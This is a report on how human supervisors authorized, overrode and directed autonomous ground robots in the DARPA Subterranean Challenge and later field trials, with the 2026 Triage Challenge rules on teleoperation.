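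Priority regions apply a priority level to a whole area, and the supervisor can limit them to certain robots or types of task. A geometric region covers everything inside a box or on one side of a boundary. A graph-based region covers a sphere on the map and everything further from the entrance along the routes through that sphere. At a fork, the supervisor could put a high-priority region at the mouth of the right-hand tunnel and a low-priority region at the mouth of the left. Robots would then favour the right-hand tunnel, including side passages that nobody had found when the supervisor drew the region.

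A low priority only delays a task, so a robot with nothing else to do can still bid on a low-priority task in a dangerous area. To keep robots out, a supervisor has to cancel tasks or give the robots other orders. Chen and colleagues report that operators sometimes drew regions too small to cover the whole target, so robots chose tasks that the operators had not intended.

The supervisor sets the longest time a robot may work out of contact. When that time is up, the robot creates a synchronizing task for itself and has to bring its data back. A longer limit allows deeper exploration but leaves the supervisor with an older map. A curfew near the end of the mission also brings robots back in time to deliver their last finds.

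The auction also includes synchronizing tasks, in which a robot carries data back. A robot that holds a copy of another's data can bid to carry both sets, so that only one robot has to interrupt its search. The supervisor sets in advance how long data may stay out of reach, and the auction determines which robot returns.

### CoSTAR's Copilot and the decision to send a robot in

CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built a planning assistant called Copilot for the supervisor. After the urban round, DARPA cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, including the supervisor. Copilot then took over from the pit crew member who had directed the supervisor's work from a paper checklist.

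For each robot, Copilot starts with a set of tasks, each with an expected duration, an earliest start, a latest end and a list of tasks that must come first. With four robots, there are about 60 tasks during setup and deployment. The planner recalculates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and also when a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy.

Each task has a precondition, an execution stage and a postcondition. For sending a robot into the course, the stages would run roughly as follows:

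1. Copilot checks the preconditions, for instance that a crew member has switched on the robot and that its software is running.
2. The supervisor gives a go or no-go.
3. After a go, the robot enters the course by itself.
4. Copilot checks the postcondition, such as whether the robot has passed the entrance.

The go/no-go requires approval before the robot acts, so a robot that gets no answer waits in the staging area. Waiting for a person does the least harm at this point in the mission, because the robot is in a safe place with a good link and the pit crew can still reach it. However, every minute of waiting after the clock starts reduces the time left for exploration.

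During setup, a pit crew member also has to press the power button, and the supervisor starts the base station's software and selects the robots. Some tasks need a person's sign-off before the next can begin. Copilot runs the others automatically unless something goes wrong.

If a task fails during execution or does not meet its postcondition, Copilot retries it several times and allows more time for it. If the retries fail, Copilot reports the problem to the supervisor, who can investigate or order another attempt. The supervisor can also reset a completed task, for example when a robot has to restart during the mission and must repeat part of the setup.

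Copilot handles a missed deadline separately from a failed task. If the planner can't find a schedule that meets all the time limits, it gradually relaxes some of them, for example by letting one robot's setup run a few minutes into the exploration hour, rather than rejecting the whole plan. In critical cases, Copilot notifies the supervisor, who can change the strategy, for instance by sending in another robot first. Copilot can therefore change the schedule without the supervisor's approval, but it needs that approval to send a robot into the course.

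In an earlier version that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, the supervisor had to start most tasks, carry out parts of them and confirm the results. The supervisor no longer had to remember the checklist but had to interact with the software more often, which became unmanageable as the team added robots. The designers automated more steps in the later version to reduce the workload rather than shift it. Their experience is a reason to avoid approval steps that require a person to confirm something the software could check.

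Copilot mainly dealt with preparing and deploying robots. Deeper in the course, CoSTAR relied on NeBula, its autonomy software. In Agha and colleagues' plan for the earlier rounds, the software monitors the robots' health, the map, the remaining time and the radio network. It can then deploy new robots or reassign active ones. For example, it might send a fast robot to collect data from one that is too slow or too low on battery to return.

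CoSTAR required approval for a robot's first task in the course but not for later changes. The supervisor could still intervene by clicking on the map to give a robot a high-priority destination or a place to drop a relay.

### How MARBLE's robots picked their next behaviour

MARBLE, a team from the University of Colorado, designed its robots to keep operating without the supervisor, whose input was meant to improve an autonomous mission. The team's decision software, BOBCAT, runs separately on each robot and recalculates its choice whenever an input changes.

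The inputs are called monitors, and each is either on or off. An appendix to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* lists them all. One monitor is on if the robot has received a message from the base station in the last three seconds. Another turns on when the robot has at least three unreported artifacts, or five minutes after it detected the first unreported one.

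The monitors activate objectives, such as finding artifacts, reporting them, staying in contact, avoiding other robots and obeying the supervisor. Each objective has a weight for its importance. BOBCAT then adds up the weights of the objectives that support each behaviour and compares the totals. The behaviours are exploring, going to a particular point, stopping, dropping a relay and going home.

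This example of the calculation uses invented weights of 4 for finding artifacts, 2 for staying in contact, 5 for reporting artifacts and 10 for the supervisor's commands. The robot has no relays left to drop, and no other robot is nearby.

| Situation | Explore | Go to a point | Go home | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of contact, nothing to report | 4 | 0 | 2 | Explores |
| Out of contact, three artifacts to report | 4 | 0 | 7 | Goes home |
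| Back in contact, but some images still unsent | 4 | 0 | 5 | Keeps going home |
| The supervisor now submits a point to explore | 0 | 4 | 5 | Keeps going home |
| The supervisor explicitly commands it to go there | 0 | 14 | 5 | Goes to the point |

Unreported artifacts made MARBLE's robots turn back, but losing contact alone did not. In the team's final configuration, an artifact counted as unreported until its image reached the base station, so a robot could keep heading home even after sending the artifact's position.

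The last two rows show that a supervisor's goal can have two strengths. When the supervisor submits a point to explore, the weight for finding artifacts moves from general exploration to that point. The goal replaces the robot's own choice of where to search, but a more urgent behaviour can still override it. An explicit command also adds the weight for the supervisor's input, and the robot follows the command if its total weight is higher than that of every other behaviour.

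MARBLE's weighting gives an operator's command a weaker guarantee than CSIRO's rule, under which a manual assignment beats a bid of any size. For an explicit command always to win, MARBLE's designers would have to give it more weight than any other behaviour could accumulate. They would also have to decide whether that is desirable, because the command would then override the stop that makes one robot wait while another passes.

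A command that would win may still have to wait for the robot to finish its current action. Most behaviours can change at any moment, but BOBCAT postpones its next calculation while the robot completes an action it can't safely interrupt.

Each MARBLE robot chose its own next behaviour from the information it had and set off without waiting for the supervisor's consent. The robots coordinated without an auction, by exchanging maps, positions and destinations. If two of them picked conflicting destinations, BOBCAT requested another one from the planner. The supervisor could follow a robot's intended route on the screen, send it elsewhere or drive it by joystick.

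### CERBERUS and the supervisor's assignments

CERBERUS, an international team that used walking and flying robots, left more of the division of work to the supervisor. The supervisor decided which robot should explore which area, and the robot worked out how to do so. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, the supervisor could give four kinds of assignment:

- Explore an area but stay within communication range.
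- Explore beyond that range for a fixed time, then return.
- Go to the edge of a particular unmapped area and explore from there.
- Go to a chosen point, as a last resort.

These are direct commands. The robots did not trade tasks, so if one found a promising passage that another was better equipped to explore, the supervisor had to reassign the robots. In the tunnel round, the team still told robots exactly how to travel. It later moved away from this, but the supervisor continued to coordinate the search.

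The software on the walking robots gives the supervisor's commands priority over requests from its other parts. It also has rules for when no command arrives. If the supervisor has allowed a robot, say, ten minutes beyond communication range, the robot starts back when that time is up. Otherwise, it retraces its path as soon as a set number of connection checks fail in a row, and continues until the link returns.

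The time allowance lets the supervisor decide, for each assignment, how long a robot may be out of contact. A robot in a side passage near the entrance might have to stay in contact, while another goes much deeper. CSIRO's limit on time out of contact served a similar purpose, but it produced a task that another robot could sometimes take over. CERBERUS ordered the robot itself to return.

Robots also backtrack if they have not moved for some time. If a robot cannot find a route to a destination chosen by its own exploration planner, the software replans automatically. If the supervisor chose the destination, the software informs the supervisor rather than substituting a different one.

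Some of the walking robots carried a zoom camera and could interrupt their exploration to use it. Once the supervisor had enabled full automatic scans, the robot did not need approval for each interruption. In this mode, the software checked how much of the surroundings the other cameras had missed. If they had missed more than half of the area that the zoom camera could cover, the robot stopped, scanned the gaps and then resumed what it had been doing.

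CERBERUS, like CSIRO Data61, left the placing of radio relays to the supervisor because it was hard to predict how signals would travel underground. A person's judgement was useful in this decision, and the robot had to be in contact anyway to receive the order.

### The designs under the four forms of authorization

Each team combined several forms of authorization, so the table classes the parts of each design separately.

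| Team | Direct command | Approval before action | Override | Advance permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO Data61 | Manual assignments, destinations and driving by hand | No task changes | Supervisor can reassign or cancel tasks that robots chose by auction | Priority regions, limit on time out of contact, curfew |
| CoSTAR | Destinations and relay drops | A robot's entry into the course | Supervisor can redirect robots that the software has given a new task | Retries, relaxed deadlines and returning after a long loss of contact |
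| MARBLE | Explicit commands and driving by hand | No task changes | Supervisor can replace a robot's chosen behaviour or destination | Weights, and rules for returning with unreported artifacts |
| CERBERUS | Areas to explore, destinations and relay drops | No task changes | Supervisor can cancel an automatic return or scan | Time allowances, returning when the link fails, automatic scans |

While a CSIRO robot is in contact, its supervisor can see it drop one task for another and can override the change. When the robot is out of contact, it makes such changes on advance permission from its designers and supervisor, and the supervisor can't see or correct them until contact resumes.

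CERBERUS relied most on direct commands to divide up the search, while CSIRO Data61 and MARBLE let the robots make most of those choices. CoSTAR's go/no-go decision was the only approval that started a robot working, and it came before the robot had a task in the course. The challenge therefore produced working examples of operators overriding robots and giving permission in advance, but it did not test a robot that stops partway through a search to ask whether it may change tasks.

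## What the Subterranean Challenge runs showed about operator intervention

In the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, the most productive recorded interventions sent robots into places that their software avoided. MARBLE's supervisor took over a robot five times in an hour, and two of those interventions led to eight of the team's 18 points. CSIRO Data61's supervisor steered much more of the search. In later trials by CSIRO, robot teams with an operator in control found 11% more artifacts than teams that chose their own tasks, but the operators took longer to check what the robots reported.

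An intervention is any operator input that changes what an autonomous robot is doing. The MARBLE and CSIRO interventions were all direct commands or overrides.

### MARBLE's five interventions

MARBLE came third, mapping 48% of the course with two four-legged Spot robots and two wheeled Huskies. The operator intervened five times, each time by teleoperating a robot.

| Mission time | Robot | Duration | Purpose | Result |
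|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02–7:02 | Spot D02 | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave passage | Reached a small cavern |
| 21:54–31:52 | Spot D01 | 9 min 58 s | Cross fog in the tunnel section | Reached several new areas |
| 35:04–35:28 | Husky H02 | 24 s | Keep away from the course exit | Succeeded |
| 39:24–42:44 | Spot D02 | 3 min 20 s | Walk down a staircase | Failed |
| 49:40–50:01 | Husky H01 | 21 s | Keep away from the course exit | Succeeded |

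Together they took 18 minutes, or 30% of the run. The supervisor gave only two other kinds of order to robots in the course. One was for a Husky to drop two radio relays. The other was for D01 to return home, which the supervisor ordered three times while driving it through the fog.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* attributes two points to intervention at the cave passage and six to intervention in the fog. A table in the same paper swaps the two figures, but the total is still eight. The robots might have scored some points elsewhere if the supervisor had left them alone, so the interventions probably added fewer than eight.

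Biggie and Heckman's *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* reports that, in a simulated run without a supervisor, the robots explored about as much of the urban section as the real team did, but much less of the tunnel and cave sections. The narrow passage and the fog were in those two sections. This supports the view that the interventions mattered, but a single simulated run is only a rough comparison and cannot show how much of the difference they caused.

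The interventions also had drawbacks that the score does not show. The supervisor launched each robot by hand, and the third launch began at 7:15, 13 seconds after the drive through the cave passage ended. A Husky may therefore have waited about four minutes for the supervisor's attention. At 39:46, D01 slipped on a rock, fell and did not get up again. The supervisor had started driving D02 towards the stairs 22 seconds earlier and was probably not watching D01. It is unknown whether closer attention would have prevented the fall.

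The supervisor also contributed without changing the robots' tasks, by recognizing and successfully reporting five artifacts that their detectors had missed, four from live video and one from stored images. The team had not originally planned to send live video and added it late, with a simple change to the network settings. The live video also made the drive through the fog possible.

### The settings that kept the robots out

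D02 did not enter the cave passage because it was too narrow for the minimum distance the robot's planner kept from every obstacle. MARBLE had chosen a cautious distance before the run to reduce the risk of falls. The supervisor could see that the gap was near the start of a corridor, which suggested that more cave lay behind it. According to Biggie and Heckman, temporarily reducing the distance would have let the planner find a way through, but the robot's decision software could not determine when that was worth the risk.

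Biggie and Heckman explain that the planner could find paths through the fog but estimated that D01 would map little new space along them, so it sent the robot elsewhere. By then the team's map had almost stopped growing, and D01 had few other places to explore. In sending D01 into the fog, the supervisor risked the robot's ability to track its position, knowing that the other three robots would carry on if it failed.

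MARBLE's longer paper gives a different account, in which the robot could not plan a route through the fog by itself. Replacing the intervention with an approval would have helped only if the planner already had a usable path. In that case, the robot could have asked to enter the fog, and a "yes" might have saved the supervisor much of the ten-minute drive.

The two accounts also give different reasons for the short interventions near the exit, which took only 45 seconds. Biggie and Heckman write that the robots were heading for the exit because the zone the planner was supposed to avoid was too small. The longer paper describes the interventions as a precaution, since the planner should have treated the staging area as already explored.

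MARBLE's software could recognize only stairs that led up, so the supervisor tried to drive the robot down the stairs manually. The attempt failed because the radio link was too intermittent.

### How CSIRO Data61 steered its robots

CSIRO Data61 finished level with CERBERUS on 23 points, according to CSIRO, and lost the tie-breaker, which depended on the time of the last successful report. Chen and colleagues divided the running time of its four ground robots into three levels of control:

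| Robot | Type | Autonomous | Guided | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Tracked | 65.8% | 4.1% | 30.0% |
| Bear | Tracked | 12.5% | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Bluey | Spot | 14.1% | 72.8% | 13.1% |
| Bingo | Spot | 10.5% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

A robot counted as autonomous while it worked on tasks the supervisor had not influenced. It counted as guided if the supervisor had assigned the task or changed its priority. It counted as directly controlled if it was following a list of commands or the supervisor was driving it.

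The guided share is a poor measure of the supervisor's workload. A priority region takes a moment to draw but can affect a robot's choices for many minutes, even while the robot is out of contact. Bluey and Bingo spent nearly three-quarters of their time on guided tasks, much of it deep in the course, where the supervisor could not have directed each move.

The two Spots went in first. One of them, Bluey, had tripped in a railway tunnel during a preliminary run, so the supervisor at first sent it from point to point to keep it away from the tunnel. Both Spots then explored on their own, following priorities the supervisor set, until they left radio range.

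The team lost contact with Bingo about 20 minutes into the run, and later with Bluey. The supervisor took Bear off exploration and sent it from point to point as a moving radio relay. Bear also dropped fixed relays on the way to keep its own link to the base. This task reallocation by direct command explains much of Bear's 72% share of direct control.

Sending Bear to restore the link may also have been partly futile. Bingo had stopped working after about 20 minutes because it could not get up from a fall, so restoring the link could at best have recovered its data. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the supervisor knew about the fall, or whether Bear restored contact with either robot. A supervisor who knows only that a robot has stopped communicating has to decide whether to send a second robot to find out why.

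Bear also provides the final's best example of a supervisor steering a robot without giving it a specific order. At a fork, the supervisor suspected that a large unexplored area lay to the right, gave exploration there a high priority and lowered the priority of the left-hand side. Bear chose a task on the right and found a large cave. As with MARBLE's narrow passage, the supervisor had inferred something about the course's shape that the robots' task scoring did not include.

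### CoSTAR's faster launches

CoSTAR's supervisor had to approve each robot's entry into the course. In the 2020 urban round, before the team used its planning assistant Copilot in competition, launching a robot took more than five and a half minutes on average. At that rate, six robots would need more than 33 minutes.

CoSTAR used Copilot and a new interface to launch six ground robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds in its first preliminary run at the 2021 event. In the second preliminary run and the final run, the first three robots met the team's goal of one minute each. Later in the final run, the supervisor added two reserves to replace robots that had failed. Kaufmann and colleagues measured these times from screen recordings and logs.

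The improvement is large, but Copilot was not the only change. The team had also redesigned its screens, automated more of the setup and practised for longer, though with a smaller crew. MARBLE relied on practice and a streamlined routine, and its supervisor spent an average of 41 seconds of mission time driving each robot in. That average excludes the gaps between launches, and MARBLE's fourth robot did not enter until 11:08. CoSTAR's system therefore sent in a whole team faster, but MARBLE's average shows that a supervisor can also launch a single robot quickly by hand.

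CoSTAR gives a measured review time of roughly 90 seconds per artifact report in its old system. The designers aimed to cut this to 15 seconds and write that keyboard shortcuts and a built-in map made that possible, but they publish no review times from the final.

The designers intended any time saved on each report to go to checking more reports, not to attending to the robots. They lowered the threshold for reporting a possible artifact so that a supervisor who reached the target could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. In the last two runs, the supervisor spent much of the time on the artifact review screen.

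### What limited the size of the team

DARPA's analysis of the final called the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter", as quoted in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024). The paper comes from a Carnegie Mellon University group and draws on the group's experience in Team Explorer, another finalist. Explorer had people remind the supervisor of tasks that were due, much as CoSTAR's pit crew did before Copilot took over.

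*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that in the earlier rounds, the workload of MARBLE's supervisor also rose substantially as the fleet grew in size and complexity. For the final, the team limited itself to four robots so that the supervisor could follow all of their data, accepting that a larger fleet might have explored faster.

CoSTAR preferred to use six robots because more would have overloaded the radio network when they returned with data, although the smaller number also kept the supervisor's workload down. It had tested its system with up to 11 vehicles and believed that the supervisor could manage more than six with the new interface.

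### Sixteen missions with and without an operator's control

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* tested how much an operator adds, using CSIRO's competition robots. It begins with four one-hour runs in Queensland caves, which the team staged after DARPA cancelled the official cave round because of the pandemic. The operators drove robots by hand for only 8.65 minutes of the four hours, mainly to send them to new areas. Redirecting robots led to two extra detections. Every run scored four points, which made the researchers wonder how much the operator was needed.

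They then ran 12 half-hour missions at CSIRO's site in Brisbane. In six, the operator could take over a robot or change its task at any time. In the other six, the robots chose all their tasks and the operator could only review artifact reports. Each of the three course layouts contained 16 artifacts, so the six missions in each condition offered 96 in total.

| Result | Operator in control | Robots choosing their own tasks |
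|---|---|---|
| Artifacts scored | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Ground covered, all runs | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled, all runs | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a report | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at a report to scoring it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

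In the missions with an operator in control, the robots spent 70% of the time on tasks that the operator had influenced and 12% on tasks they chose themselves. The operators drove them manually for about two minutes per mission on average. Most of the advantage therefore came with occasional direction, such as a priority region or a point to visit, rather than with manual driving.

The benefit of having an operator varied a great deal between pairs of missions. On one layout, the team with an operator was 11.5 minutes faster to reach 15 artifacts than the robots alone. On another, the robots alone found all 16 about four minutes sooner. The operator helped most where an added obstacle narrowed a passage. In one autonomous run, a robot squeezed past such an obstacle but generated no task on the far side, so it did not continue. The operator said that giving it a couple of points to drive to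 would probably have solved the problem.

### How far to trust the comparison

The only two operators were experts who had done about 100 competition-style runs. They knew the robots' weaknesses and the kind of test site they would be searching. The results show what a skilled operator can add to this system, and a fire crew with a few days' training might add less.

Each operator also always ran a layout with full control first and then watched the robots search it alone. By the second mission, the operator had seen the course and could recognize many of the artifacts. This could explain part of the faster reviewing in the autonomous missions, as could the fact that the operator had little else to do.

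A person confirmed the artifacts in both conditions, so the "autonomous" score also depended on human work. The operators could correct an artifact's type or position only when they had control of the robots. In one mission, an operator gained at least one point by working out an object's position from the map. One autonomous mission lost two artifacts because the operator classified them after the 30-minute limit. The gap of nine artifacts therefore includes some differences in reporting as well as searching.

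The difference between two emergency stops and three could easily be chance, so it doesn't support a conclusion about safety. A safety observer also walked behind every robot, ready to stop it, and one operator said they worried less about damage because of these observers. Operators don't have that reassurance when robots are deep in a collapsed building.

The workload result is clearer, though it comes from the same two people. After the missions with control, they reported significantly higher mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort, but didn't rate their own performance significantly better. One operator said that holding the joystick for one robot made it impossible to attend to anything else.

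In the slower reviews, an operator who was steering robots left a report unopened for an average of 1 minute 43 seconds, even though reports were the only way to score. A robot that stopped to ask permission to change tasks would probably have waited in the same queue. If it asked six times in a half-hour mission and waited that long each time, it would stand still for more than ten minutes.

### When the operators chose to step in

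In interviews after each mission, the operators said they intervened to save time, to cover areas they thought the robots would reach too late, and to help with difficult terrain. One also admitted to wanting to intervene more when in a bad mood after trouble with the robots. Another recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the software took control and rolled robots over, damaging them.

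The two operators had expected some of the robots' choices to waste time, but in the autonomous missions they saw the robots cover the area anyway. This changed their minds, and both said they would leave the robots alone more often in future. One recommended that new operators start by watching autonomous runs.

Operators still could not always tell why a robot had made a choice, and they did not always notice when one needed help. For example, an operator might not notice a motor fault until they next looked at that robot and saw that it had not moved. Some interventions were therefore probably unnecessary and others came late. Better information from the robots could reduce both problems.

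### An experiment that built in the cost of intervening

*Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) found that a robot team performed worse under "intervention", in which the operator took a robot away for some other purpose and its assigned task failed. The study compared this with "collaboration", in which the operator drove a robot to help it complete its assigned task, and with teams that had no operator. Software simulated both the operator and four to ten robots on nuclear decommissioning jobs.

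The chance that a robot would fail a task was

P(failure) = (D + T) / 200

where D is the radiation dose the robot has accumulated, including the dose from this task, and T is the task's difficulty, both on a scale up to 100. Collaboration cut T to a third. For a robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60, the chance of failure fell from 50% to 30%.

Compared with no involvement, collaboration reduced the number of failed tasks by an average of 2.8 per run, while intervention increased it by 9.1. These results do not support the researchers' general advice that designers avoid human intervention if they can, because the model assumed that collaboration helps and that intervention makes a task fail. The model also did not count anything the operator did with the robot after taking it over, so MARBLE's drive through the fog would count only as time taken from D01's previous task.

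Intervention disrupted smaller teams more. Each run had seven available jobs, each made up of two or three tasks. With a central planner, intervention reduced the average number of jobs completed from 5.85 to 3.85 for teams of four robots, but only from 6.45 to 6.20 for teams of ten, because another robot could usually take over the abandoned task. An operator who pulls one robot out of a small team should therefore expect to lose more of the planned work, and an approval screen could show this expected loss.

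### Novices and experts at the same moment of trouble

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied people with less experience than CSIRO's operators. They recruited 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced users. Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems, based on CSIRO's competition software and real field challenges. At a set point in each system, the robot got stuck or made a bad decision.

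Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a point to drive to. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. All participants saw the same robot behaviour until they intervened, which a field trial could not have guaranteed.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall, while more experienced participants gave it time to recover. The robot covered significantly more ground after the experienced participants' interventions than it did alone, but not after the novices'. In one scenario, the robot did better without intervention because it was making reasonable progress until late in the mission.

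Confidence did not reliably indicate skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced users at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2. Yet the middle group's interventions worked better than the novices'. Eight of the 27 participants did not provide usable ratings.

Five experienced users are too few to represent experts in general. The analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The scenario explained about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did. Because participants could not correct a bad intervention, the study may make novices look worse than they would in a real mission, where they could try again.

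Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice a problem, a preference the competition runs could not show. It was strongest among novices, while experienced users were more willing to step in without being asked. Asking for help is not the same as proposing a new task and waiting for approval, but in both cases the operator doesn't have to spot the right moment to intervene.

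### What the teams recommended

The recommendations mostly address specific problems from the runs and trials.

| Team | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | Fixed settings kept robots out of the cave passage and the fog | Let robots weigh a risk against the possible gain and the state of the whole mission |
| MARBLE | A fallen Spot could not get up or recover its position | Automatic self-righting and a reset of the position software |
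| CSIRO Data61 | The supervisor had to guess why a robot had chosen a task | Show whether the reason was a conflict, a priority region or a manual assignment |
| CSIRO Data61 | The supervisor used replayed warnings to tell when contact was back | A distinct sound for lost and regained contact |
| CSIRO Data61 | Priority regions missed part of the intended area | Easier drawing, and changes after the region has been sent |
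| CSIRO's 16-mission study | Operators could not tell what robots were finding difficult | Have robots report the difficulty and their plan for dealing with it |
| CoSTAR | Setup used up exploration time | Automate launch chores and keep the supervisor's decision to send a robot in |
| Explorer | Commands from the operator and the software could conflict | Let the operator choose the level of autonomy, and pass all commands through one point |

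CSIRO's sound signal is probably the easiest of these to implement. The supervisor discovered its use by accident. The interface played missed warnings when a robot reconnected, so hearing one meant the link was back. An order has the best chance of arriving then, and the supervisor can check whether the robot changed its task while disconnected.

Explaining a robot's choice is harder. A label such as "priority region" would show the supervisor which rule applied, but not whether the choice was good. It would still have helped when a robot went to the wrong task because a region was badly drawn.

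### Whether to reduce the operator's role

Biggie and Heckman want robots eventually to decide for themselves in situations like the cave passage and the fog. They argue that designers cannot write rules for every combination of terrain, map and mission, and suggest that robots learn to explore by trial and error, with rewards for good results. They acknowledge that such methods had mostly worked in simulation or on fairly simple terrain. As they also say, MARBLE's run is evidence for keeping the supervisor in the meantime.

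Sriganesh and colleagues favor keeping the operator's control adjustable. Their later system has four levels, from driving by hand to full exploration, and the operator can change the level for each task. The robot will not enter a mode it cannot safely use, for instance if the required positioning software has not started. The screen also hides actions that are not currently possible, so the operator has fewer choices but still makes the decision.

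In the 2019 tunnel round, CSIRO's operator relied on driving the robots and setting points for them to visit, and struggled to keep an overview. In the urban round, the robots were highly autonomous and explored without intervention, and the team learned that a person could have given them useful directions. CSIRO combined the two approaches for the final. The 16-mission study also recommends keeping an operator for now, but suggests that operators either control fewer robots or give up some control so that they can respond faster.

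Kaufmann and colleagues on team CoSTAR hoped to measure the operator's workload with wearable sensors and have Copilot take it into account when scheduling tasks. The operator would keep the same authority, but Copilot would adjust how often it prompted them to use it. The team had not yet tested whether a sensor can distinguish an operator who is too busy to answer from one who is concentrating on the right problem.

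Sriganesh and colleagues also drop the competition's limit of one supervisor. In their system, several operators can share the robots, but each robot takes commands from only one operator at a time. Operators request control of a robot, and the software denies the request if a colleague has locked it. This would let one person drive a robot through fog while another watches the other robots, but moving a robot to a more urgent task could depend on a colleague releasing it first.

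## Real disasters and new competitions, 2016–2026

Robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge found and assessed simulated casualties without asking for permission. In the November 2026 finals, a crew could take over a robot and send it elsewhere. A team lost a 15-point bonus if medics did this for more than 40% of a run. DARPA did not allow crews to take part in the medical assessments.

At the chemical plant fire in Germany in 2024, by contrast, people directed every movement of the robot that opened the valve.

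### Direct command in the field

The European TRADR project took robots to Amatrice, Italy, after the 2016 earthquake. The German plant fire in 2024 is a single case, and assigning tasks there was fairly simple because the crew had time for a briefing and knew what the job was. In a search, new possibilities keep turning up after the robots have gone in, so the operator has more decisions to make and less time to consult anyone.

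The equipment US responders tried in 2026 was also built around remote control. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes an assessment in El Paso, Texas, by the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security. The robot is a four-legged Spot with an arm and extra communications equipment. Responders can move it into a hazardous area from a distance, look around through its cameras and collect readings. Its maker calls it Cerberus, but it is not one of the robots from the Subterranean Challenge team of the same name.

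The responders also assessed mobile ad hoc networks, in which radios relay messages to one another without a fixed base station. Such a network could let an operator keep direct command of a robot deeper inside a building, but it would not reduce the number of decisions the operator has to make.

### From the first Triage Challenge to the finals

Triage is the quick sorting of casualties by how urgently they need care. The Triage Challenge tested whether drones and ground robots could do the first round of sorting from a distance, so that medics could go straight to the people in most danger. Actors and mannequins played the casualties, and the robots were not allowed to touch them.

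At the first event, in Georgia in 2024, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to assess the casualties on a course. They did not have to report exact locations, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. The robots' software already analysed the sensor data by itself (DARPA, 2024). For the second event, in 2025, DARPA added requirements for accurate locations and what it called full autonomy.

The 2025 scoring also gave robots a reason to change task during a run. DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists bonus points for finding a casualty early and separate points for reassessing one whose condition had changed. A robot that went back to check on a casualty could earn the reassessment points but would find the next person later.

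The finals took place at Disaster City, a training site near College Station, Texas. Every team first ran four courses, called gates, which separately tested finding casualties, triaging them quickly, assessing their injuries in detail, and measuring their heart and breathing rates. The best four teams then worked with medics on a larger course, and the best two of those competed in a championship round.

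To qualify for the runs with medics, a team had to operate autonomously for at least 60% of each run at the first three gates. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, an outline published before the finals, calls this passing the gates "at full autonomy". In 2026, the phrase therefore allowed manual control for up to 40% of each run. It may have meant something different in 2025, so the change from full autonomy to 60% does not prove that DARPA relaxed its requirement.

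### Who could give orders in 2026

The Subterranean Challenge had allowed only one person per team to communicate with the robots on the course. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (final version, 24 August 2026) allowed more, with up to five people in a team's staging area at the gates and six in the runs with medics. One or two were supervisors, each with a base station, the computer that connects the crew to the robots. The others could be operators, who could drive a robot, or safety officers, who could stop one. Nobody could change roles during a run.

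Each robot under manual control needed its own operator. In the runs with medics, a team could have ten robots active at once, so with a crew of six, at least four would have to choose their own routes or stand still.

DARPA also let crew members at the gates see only where the software had located casualties, not how it had assessed them. An operator there could send a robot to a casualty the other robots had missed, but could not use the assessments to pick the most urgent one. Teams working with medics could see the assessments.

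At the gates and in the championship, the supervisor sat in a tent away from the launch area and could talk to the people there only by radio. They could discuss safety, batteries and technical faults, but DARPA would disqualify the run if anyone described the course or the casualties. So a crew member at the launch area who spotted a casualty could not tell the supervisor to redirect a robot. In the semi-final runs with medics, the whole crew was together and could talk freely.

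### What counted as an order

While a robot was on the course, the supervisor was allowed only to teleoperate it, communicate for safety or trigger an emergency stop. DARPA defined teleoperation to include any use of a controller, keyboard or mouse, not only driving by hand.

| What a crew member might want to do | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Drive a robot by hand | Allowed, and counted as teleoperation |
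| Click on a map to send a robot elsewhere | Not mentioned separately, but any use of a mouse counts as teleoperation |
| Stop a robot in an emergency | Allowed |
| Restart a robot that a safety officer has stopped | Only the supervisor may authorize and carry out the restart |
| Mark a region of interest or a casualty for the triage software | Forbidden |
| Confirm or reject the software's triage category | Apparently forbidden |
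| Send in a casualty report by hand | Forbidden |

The rule about confirming a triage category is an incomplete sentence, but it directly follows the examples of forbidden input, which suggests that confirmation was also forbidden. If DARPA enforced the rule that way, it reversed an important part of the Subterranean Challenge, where four of the finalist teams had a person approve every report of a find.

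The number of casualties helps explain such a rule. The final scenario had 54, according to Violante (2026) in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. With the CoSTAR team's old system in the Subterranean Challenge, reviewing each report took about 90 seconds. At that speed, one person would need 81 minutes to confirm 54 casualties. Even at CoSTAR's target of 15 seconds, the job would take 13.5 minutes, nearly half of a 30-minute run.

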